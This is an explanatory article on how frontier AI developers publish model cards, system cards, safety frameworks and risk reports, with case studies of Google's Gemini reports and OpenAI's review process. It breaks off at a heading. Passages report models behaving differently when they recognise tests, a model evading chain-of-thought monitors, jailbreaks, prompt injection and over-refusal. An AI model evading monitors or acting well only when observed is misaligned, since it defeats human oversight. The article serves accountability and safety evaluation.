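# What frontier AI developers publish about safety before and after releasing a model, and how outsiders can check it

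## What developers publish about a model, and how the practice began

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, today usually a large language model, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models available. A small group of companies builds these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes an account of what the model can do, which dangerous abilities it tested for, what safeguards it added and why it decided to release the model. Researchers first proposed such accounts in 2018, for much simpler software. In 2023 and 2024, companies promised governments they would publish them, and a few legislatures have since turned parts of that promise into law.

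Most of what developers publish takes one of four forms. A *model card* is a short document describing a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A *system card* is longer and also covers safeguards, risk tests and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A *risk report* is a periodic assessment of the risk from all of a company's models, including ones the public cannot use. Companies use these names inconsistently. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprints of Trust* that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google preferred model cards and Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes" that served much the same purpose. They found no common structure across these documents.

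### From the model card to the system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed the model card after a run of failures in commercial face recognition. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that such systems did not detect her face, and she later showed with colleagues that their errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women. These errors were discovered only after the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- to two-page record of its developer, version, intended and out-of-scope uses, evaluation data and results. The results had to be reported separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations such as age and gender, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. They wrote two example cards, one for a model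 that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

Two features of that proposal have lasted. Developers write the cards for their own models, and they can withhold commercial secrets. Mitchell and colleagues said that a card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. The format spread widely on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,000 cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on a model's downloads. By mid-2025, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, the library held over 1.7 million models, but more than half of the repositories had incomplete documentation.

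Unlike a smile detector, which has one job, a chatbot has thousands, and what its users see depends on filters, usage rules and monitoring as well as on the model. Meta made this argument under the name "system-level transparency", and OpenAI adopted the idea for GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). OpenAI's technical report on the model (OpenAI, 2023) includes a long system card after the appendix.

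OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* set the pattern for much that followed. It compares two versions of the model: GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, the version it meant to release. More than 50 outside experts red-teamed the model (probed it for weaknesses) in fields from biorisk and cybersecurity to law and education. OpenAI's staff also built automatic tests using prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human readers then judged the answers. A preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own.

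OpenAI was fairly candid about the weak points, warning that it had cherry-picked the printed examples, that its experts came mostly from English-speaking Western countries and that its safeguards remained "brittle in some cases". Training ended in August 2022 and the experts began work that month, but OpenAI ran its internal adversarial test of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before release. Staff had tested similar versions earlier, but four days was still a short time in which to act on anything new.

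### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card describes tests that have already happened. It is hard to judge whether those were the right tests, and whether the company should have released the model given the results, unless the company committed itself beforehand. A safety framework is meant to set out those commitments. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 19 September of that year.

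Most frameworks centre on the *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two. A model at the "High" level, for example one that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine define capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often tests take place, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. All twelve include a commitment to some form of internal or external oversight.

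The risk report is newer. In February 2026 Anthropic published one on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and two weeks later it rewrote its framework to require broader reports regularly. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires one every three to six months. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic may redact information for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons, but it commits to disclosing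 that each redaction exists.

### What appears at each stage of a model's life

The documents cluster around one moment, the general release. The table gives the usual pattern; companies depart from it in both directions.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer normally publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff train the model and test intermediate versions | Nothing on the model itself; the safety framework is already public |
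| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | Usually nothing |
| Limited preview | Selected outsiders get access | Varies: a card at once, or findings held over for the general release |
| General release | Customers or the public get access | A system card or model card |
| Update | The developer changes the model or its safeguards | A new card or an addendum for a large change; brief notes or nothing for a small one |
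| Retirement | The developer withdraws the model | A notice to customers, seldom anything on safety |

The preview stage can produce evidence that no laboratory test would. OpenAI let a small group try GPT-4's ability to interpret images before offering it widely. One early partner was Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and partially sighted people. OpenAI published what it learned only after the preview, in its *GPTV System Card* (2023).

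Internal deployment leaves a larger gap, because a model can write code, run experiments and act on company systems for months while nobody outside knows its test results. Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap by requiring an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself reaches that judgement, so the company can take a long time to reach it without missing the deadline.

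Updates raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic argued in its policy proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that developers should publish a system card at deployment and revise it when they have "substantially revised" the model. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer decides what counts as substantial. A small change in training can alter how a model treats its users without changing any headline score.

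### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed "to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may hold back results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible.

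The numbered commitment, which the companies would expect others to hold them to, contains no deadline. A strict reader could find one in the preamble, which lists making test results public among a company's duties before it introduces a product.

Its scope is also narrow. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien singled out the explicit focus on frontier models, but the wording is narrower still. It covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Taken literally, the wording requires no report for a model that only equals its best competitor or for one that stays inside the company.

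In October 2023, companies including Google accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty to report capabilities and limitations. Six companies published safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

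*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as held by the policy archive AGORA, contains three commitments about publication. Signatories will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out their risk assessments and safeguards, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will also explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks, which a company that involves no outsiders can do by saying so.

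The Seoul text gives no date for reports on individual models either, but it says each company had to publish its safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) placed that summit in early 2025. The deadline makes this promise easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. As of December 2025, it included none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

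Late system cards can't be counted in the same way, because nobody agreed on a deadline for publishing them. Critics have instead appealed to the spirit of the pledges. For example, when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation.

### What the numbers measure

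A modern system card can contain hundreds of figures. Some are *safety metrics*, which are measured quantities related to harm. Others are *responsibility metrics*, which concern a company's conduct towards users and the public: bias, privacy, the treatment of users in distress, or whether staff completed a review. It is also useful to sort the figures by what the testers counted, because each kind can mislead readers differently.

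Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Some are exams in virology or computer security. Others are uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model and the testers compare the results. The risk is that scores can be too low, because testers who prompt the model badly or give it too few attempts will report a weaker ability than it has. Only seven of the twelve published frameworks address this problem. In October 2024, in a review of its first year under its framework, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several tries.

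The harmful-answer rate is the share of dangerous or abusive requests that a model fulfils. It means little without the rate of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful-answer rate of zero. The classifier that marks the answers can also be wrong. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI gave the example of a harmless love story that a biased filter might flag as unsafe because its characters are queer.

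A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Developers usually report resistance to jailbreaks as the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were. If a single attempt works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A safeguard that blocks almost every attempt may therefore still fail against anyone who spends a few hours trying.

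When a model acts as an *agent*, using software tools over many steps to finish a task, testers examine its actions as well as its answers. They record whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection), exceeds its permissions or conceals a mistake. By 2025 such testing was standard. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, for example, list prompt-injection and computer-use risks among the contents of the system card for Claude Opus 4.1. Each test is normally one run of a task, so the length of the task matters. The realism of the setting also matters, since a model may behave differently when it has real access to exploit.

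Developers calculate rates of harm in real use from their own logs after release. These rates measure what most people care about, how often harm occurs, but they can look very different depending on the denominator. Suppose that one message in 10,000 draws a harmful answer and that a typical user sends 100 messages a week. If the harmful answers fall at random, about 1% of users will receive one in any given week, so a developer could accurately report the rate as either 0.01% of messages or 1% of users per week.

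The remaining kind describes the review itself: who tested the model, for how long, with what access, and who decided to release it. A test by an *external evaluator*, a person or body outside the developer, carries different weight depending on whether the evaluator had two days with a public chatbot or a month with a version with its safeguards removed.

### Three harmful answers in a thousand

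Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 test prompts and finds three harmful answers, a measured rate of 0.3%. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind might have produced one harmful answer, or six, so the true rate could be some way from 0.3%. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from roughly 0.06% to 0.9%, a difference of a factor of about fourteen. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a test of this size would produce three or more harmful answers only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would be equally rare.

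With 300 harmful answers in 100,000 prompts, the rate would again be 0.3%, but the interval would shrink to between 0.27% and 0.34%. Even zero harmful answers in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.37%. Comparisons between models are affected most. If the developer's next model gives eight harmful answers in 1,000, the measured rate has nearly tripled, but two equally safe models would differ by at least that much in over a fifth of such comparisons. A reader who sees only "0.3%" and "0.8%" cannot tell how uncertain the figures are. Mitchell and colleagues' two-page card already included a heading for this, "variation approaches", under which the developer explains how it estimated the uncertainty in a figure.

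The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the prompts are independent, so if the 1,000 prompts are really twenty basic requests reworded fifty times each, the true uncertainty is much larger. It also doesn't reflect where the prompts came from. A rate of 0.3% is a strong result on questions that experts wrote to defeat the model, but on ordinary customer traffic it could mean a great many harmful answers a day. If the developer trained the model on similar prompts, the rate may not hold for prompts unlike them.

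The reader also needs to know the exact model version, because versions that share a name can behave quite differently, as OpenAI's card shows for GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch. Whether safeguards were on matters just as much. Testing the bare model shows what a thief with a stolen copy would have, while testing the whole product, filters included, shows what a customer would encounter. Grading errors can also be large enough to obscure a rate this small. A classifier that wrongly flags three in every thousand harmless answers would produce the 0.3% even if every answer were harmless.

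Readers can ask two questions about any release, incident or risk report. The first is whether the developer published it in time. Neither pledge sets a date for a report on a model, so the most natural test is whether people could read it when they were first exposed to the model. For a model in internal use, that may be long before any launch. The second is whether the report gives the sample size, the source of the prompts, the model version and the state of the safeguards, which readers need to interpret the numbers.

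PBS noted in 2023 that some of the White House commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A full *audit* is independent verification against a stated standard, with access to information that is not public. Outsiders can check part of a system card without such access. For example, a researcher with an ordinary account can send a released model 1,000 prompts and count the harmful answers. But the researcher would need the developer to grant access to retest a version that never left the company, search the usage logs or find out what the executives knew when they approved the release.

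## Google's Gemini reports, from a late six-page card to a 217-page safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, free to anyone, under the label "Experimental". It claimed the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests. A few days later, Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

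Google published the documents in stages. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Nolan and Kahn that staff had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the card was missing because Google considered the release experimental. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that remark and what followed. On 16 April, 22 days after the first release, Google released a "Preview" version, essentially the same model, with a six-page card that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google edited the card to refer to "third party external testers", without naming any. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the public first got the model.

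*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI in late August, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust." They objected that Google still refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had taken part in the testing. They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester and give the test dates.

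Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those it made at Seoul, and that AISI and other third parties had checked Gemini 2.5. Reporters had asked for that information in April, but Google did not provide it until five months after the release. The statement Nolan quotes contains no dates, so readers cannot tell whether AISI checked the model before its release.

### Whether Google broke its pledges

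When the six-page card came out, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On timing, the wording favours Google, since neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul one sets a date and Google did eventually publish a report. A critic has to argue that a promise to report on a release implies reporting at the time of release. That reading is sensible, because otherwise a company could keep the promise by publishing after everyone had moved on to the next model, but the companies never put it in writing.

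Google would find it harder to argue that the White House pledge didn't cover the model, because its own marketing called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". Transformer cited that claim to argue that the model was powerful enough to fall under the pledge.

The card's contents are also open to criticism, since the same pledge calls for the results of adversarial testing. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, complained that the card lacked key results of this kind, such as details of attempts to get bioweapon instructions from the model. He suggested on X that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had adopted a new policy of withholding results until every Google user had the model. If Google's statement about pre-release testing was accurate, the second explanation seems more likely,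 and Google could have published at least some results in March.

PauseAI bases its case on two of the Seoul commitments. It accuses Google of violating the spirit of Commitment I, which is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. This is the weaker charge, because a late card does not show that Google skipped the assessment. PauseAI has a better case on Commitment VIII, which is to explain what part outsiders play, because Google did not mention outsiders in its first card and did not answer direct questions about government testers. Google could argue that the commitment is to explain its general process rather than to list each model's testers, but that defence would be stronger if the card had described any outside involvement.

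### What counts as a release

The labels "experimental" and "preview" are Google's own, and neither pledge uses them. Some such distinction is reasonable, since an early version may change every few weeks and a long report on the April model could mislead people using the June one. Google relied on the distinction when it told Kahn and Nolan that the detailed technical report would come with the final version.

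But the labels had little effect on who could use the model. Anyone could use it in March, and by mid-April Google was also making it widely available to American college students. Someone looking for help with a weapon would have got the same answers whatever the label. If early versions are likely to change, the developer can publish a short card immediately and revise it, as software makers do with release notes.

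The label can also exempt a company from publishing a card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public index, has entries for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. A footnote explains that Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Under that rule, a developer could release a model to the public and withdraw it months later without having to publish a card.

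In the same month, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It told the press that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had received a safety evaluation. The lawmakers' proposed definition of deployment would have settled Google's case but not OpenAI's, which depended on the meaning of "frontier".

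Google said it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Further training for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity can markedly change a model's behaviour, and Bankston worried that versions fine-tuned in this way would then have no results of their own. Google did at least give individual versions their own short cards. By November 2026 its index had 28 entries for Gemini models, including separate ones for image, audio and computer-use versions.

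The index is less helpful for checking whether a card was late, because it gives only one "published or updated" date for each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025. The index doesn't show that the first card appeared in April, or that the model had been public since March.

### The review inside Google

Google describes its internal review only in general terms. In its April 2025 statement, the company referred to "development evaluations" and "assurance evaluations", both carried out before release. According to a summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the major developers' cards, the card for Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, lists evaluations during training and for deployment, human and automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. Google DeepMind (2025) says the Responsibility and Safety Council works across teams to monitor emerging risks, review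 ethics and safety assessments and put mitigations in place.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets out the standing policy behind the most serious tests. Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 revision added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the changes, explains that a tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk when the risk is significant but still below the critical level. The revision also raised the security standard for models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

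Outsiders can confirm some of this by comparing later reports with the public framework. Google (2025) also reports that the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate is evidence that Google has a management process, but it does not show that a particular model passed a particular test or that the council has ever delayed a launch.

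Former employees are one of the few other sources. In March 2025, Wired reported that Google had a record of rushing product tests to launch sooner, and that several reviewers had quit because they felt their concerns about launches "weren't fully addressed". Transformer, which relayed the story, added that Google's trust and safety teams had created new roles after the complaints. These accounts concern Google's products in general, so they don't show whether the review of Gemini 2.5 Pro was rushed, but they make it harder to assume that a review was good just because it took place.

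### Changes without a starting rate

Even when a Gemini card arrives on time, its safety figures can be difficult to use because Google has often reported them as changes from an earlier model instead of as rates. *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing* noted Google's 2025 disclosure that Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely than Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce answers that broke the company's safety guidelines. On 1 August, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for a version that works on a problem along several lines in parallel. *AI #128*, a weekly round-up on the forum LessWrong, highlighted a figure of −10% for instruction following among that card's safety results, which Google attributed to over-refusal.

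The Flash model gave more answers that it should have withheld, and Deep Think refused more requests that it should have met. Google was candid to publish both results. However, readers can't work out how often the model fails from a figure such as −10%.

If a card reports that violations of the developer's rules rose by 10%, the rate could have risen by a tenth of its former value or by ten percentage points. The table shows both results for three invented starting rates.

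| Earlier model's violation rate (invented) | New rate if it grew by a tenth | New rate if it rose ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 55% | 60% |

The same "+10%" could describe a model that breaks the rules once in 180 answers or one that breaks them in most answers. A footnote giving the unit as percentage points rules out one of the two columns but still leaves rates from 10.5% to 60%. Such a rise would multiply violations by 21 in the top row but increase them by only a fifth in the bottom row.

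A reported fall in violations is slightly more informative. If the violation rate fell by ten percentage points, the earlier model must have broken the rules at least 10% of the time on that test, which its own card may not have made clear.

Relative figures can also hide a decline in safety across several models. If three successive models had violation rates of 5%, 11% and 8%, the third model's card would truthfully report an improvement of three percentage points, even though that model is worse than the first. A reader could add up the changes from card to card to find the overall change, but only if the developer used the same test throughout and compared each model with the one immediately before it.

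A developer might fear that a newspaper would report an absolute rate measured on deliberately provocative prompts as if it applied to ordinary conversations. The remedy is to publish the rate with a description of the prompts.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to the Gemini 3.5 models

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and its model card on 18 November 2025. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than in previous cards. It also published a separate report assessing the model against the company's Frontier Safety Framework. In that report, Google DeepMind described its estimates of how much harm a given misuse scenario might cause as "highly uncertain" because it lacked historical data, and said it used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved attention.

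Google again did not name its outside testers, and Zvi argued that this left readers with nothing to verify. He did not expect testers to finish a careful report by launch day, but thought they could confirm the basic facts that Google gave and state that they had found nothing alarming enough to stop the release. On 11 December, about three weeks after the launch, Google DeepMind listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. This was much faster than the five months it took for AISI's name to emerge, but still too late for anyone deciding at launch whether to trust the model.

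Outsiders with ordinary access could run their own tests. In August 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how often models agree to argue for plainly harmful positions, for example by trying to persuade somebody to commit violence. The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests, including ones about mass murder and torture. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each complied with less than 10%.

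FAR.AI counted attempts at persuasion, not successes, and tested only one narrow kind of request. But because it published rates and kept the topics constant, readers can see that compliance nearly tripled between two Gemini generations and that the newer model complied far more often than its main competitors. Publishing only the change between generations would have left out the comparison with competitors.

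In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, which lets a model use far more computation to answer each question, and people then disputed whether the update needed its own safety documentation. Zvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, quotes an argument that the update probably changed little. According to this argument, companies wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra computation when answering made much difference, and they should now test each model with a generous budget, such as $1,000 of computation, and good supporting software. If Google had already tested Gemini 3 Pro this way, Deep Think would mostly make existing abilities easier for casual users to reach.

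The argument depends on that condition, because a developer that tested the base model only at ordinary settings would not know what the expensive mode could do. The difference can be large. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%, according to *AI #128*. Google had also set a precedent by publishing a card for 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, but its index has no entry for a Gemini 3 Deep Think. The index does include Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), dated 19 February.

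After that, the cards became routine. Google's index lists one for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and one each for Flash 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 between July and September. It lists none for the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported that Google had planned to release that model in 2026 but skipped it in favour of Gemini 4. Google publishes a card when it releases a model, so what it learned from an abandoned one may stay inside the company.

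### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Members of Google's Fairwind programme, a group of vetted cybersecurity defenders, got it first. Google said in a blog post, quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, that it was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release. Paying developers and subscribers to a $100-a-month plan got access next, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks new models.

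The index dates Argon's card 13 October, the same day Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post introducing its approach to the model's safety. Google therefore seems to have timed its documents to the wider release rather than to the first outside use. That is easier to defend than the delay of 2025, because the early users were a limited group of trusted partners. Google's own staff had started even earlier, and by the announcement its engineers were using Argon for daily work such as debugging and had applied its memory optimisations across the company's data centres.

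The card is 14 pages long, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds another 217. The long report devotes 34 pages to misuse, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then cyberattacks, then harmful manipulation. For each area, Google sets out the threats it considered, its assessment against the critical level and the work of independent testers. Another eight pages describe tests of the safeguards, including how well they withstand jailbreaks.

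Google's main finding is that Argon is a significant step up in dangerous ability. In a passage that Zvi reproduces from the executive summary, the company writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching critical levels for helping cyberattackers and for supplying dangerous biological information. It says the same of a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to evade human oversight. Google does not claim that Argon has reached these levels or that it is safely below them. In response, the company added safeguards, including a system that monitors AI agents and responds to what they do.

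Google also published its first assessments of how far AI has automated Google's AI research, how likely its models are to escape human control, and what tendencies a model shows when nobody is steering it towards harm. Google concludes that some parts of the research now run automatically with people still involved, but that AI has not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. The automation assessment is relevant to internal deployment, which a launch-day card normally leaves out.

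Models of this kind write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and Google's monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour. If Google rewarded a model in training for reasoning that passed the monitors, the model might learn to misbehave without writing anything suspicious, which would make future monitoring less trustworthy. The report says that Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, and it urges other developers to do the same. Outsiders cannot check this claim from the released model and have to rely on Google's word.

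Some of the most useful material is unflattering. Zvi reports that Argon recognises test situations much more often than earlier models did, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. He quotes reasoning in which the model decides not to tamper with a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason might not apply where no researcher was looking. Argon could also often defeat the chain-of-thought monitors when it had a motive to, though it did worse on hard tasks as a result.

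Zvi welcomed the report's length but still found the report frustrating, because he often had no way to interpret its scores. Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi's sharpest criticism is that it chose whichever made Argon look better, most clearly in the results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To use invented numbers, if 3.1 Pro failed a test 4% of the time, 3.8 Flash 9% and Argon 6%, Argon's failure rate would be a third lower than Flash's but 50% higher than Pro's.

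Google also does not give the actual rates behind one of its headline improvements. It reports that hallucinations, or confident false statements, are down by more than two thirds, which could mean a fall from 90% to under 30% or from 3% to under 1%. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 54% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to Engadget. Its test differs from Google's, so these figures cannot supply the missing rates, but they let readers compare the two companies' models.

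The card's account of red-teaming is less detailed. Google writes that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but gives neither the thresholds nor the results. Zvi said the wording did not reassure him. Readers can't tell from it whether Google set the thresholds before testing and kept to them, which would be real evidence of a working review, or whether staff adjusted them after seeing the results, in which case meeting them would be worth little as evidence.

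Google, like its competitors, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement instead of relying on a single score. Zvi thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and "utterly fails" in one whose safety work is for show. He considers the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything in advance. Google does take about three pages to set out the key assumptions behind its judgement on loss of control, so critics who disagree with the conclusion can at least say which assumption they think is wrong.

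## GPT-5.3-Codex and whether OpenAI followed its published review process

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies who reviews a model, what evidence they receive and which safeguards each level of danger requires, so Zvi's complaint that no large developer will commit to anything in advance is a little unfair to OpenAI. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and within days a watchdog group accused it of skipping one of those safeguards. The dispute is largely about one row of a table, and it was possible for outsiders to raise it only because OpenAI had published the rule.

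### The review on paper

The framework covers three fields in which a model could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The review applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and to any agent that represents a substantial advance, even one that only OpenAI's staff will use.

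The review begins with automated tests. OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that a model has reached the High or Critical level. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a trial with outside experts.

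For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for further tests, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests alternatives.

OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

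| Step | Who acts | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Staff, sometimes with outside testers | Scope and results in the system card |
| Capabilities Report | Staff write it; the Safety Advisory Group reviews it | The level OpenAI assigned, with reasons |
| Safeguards Report | Staff write it; the Safety Advisory Group judges it | Information on the safeguards, if the model is High or above |
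| Recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | None promised, though a card may mention a finding |
| Decision to release | Chief executive or designee | The reasoning for the decision |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee, board | None promised |

OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Its employees can see more by requesting a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations. Outsiders learn the conclusion and part of the evidence, but usually not whether anyone in the group objected or whether the chief executive overruled the group.

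In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said this version of the framework brought "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or only allows, and titled their paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The text supports that conclusion. The safeguards in its appendix are only examples, and outside testing happens only when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible. OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, although it must announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor.

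OpenAI's framework leaves the company so much discretion that it is difficult to violate, but its table of capability levels uses the word "require", and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with that word.

### A High rating as a precaution

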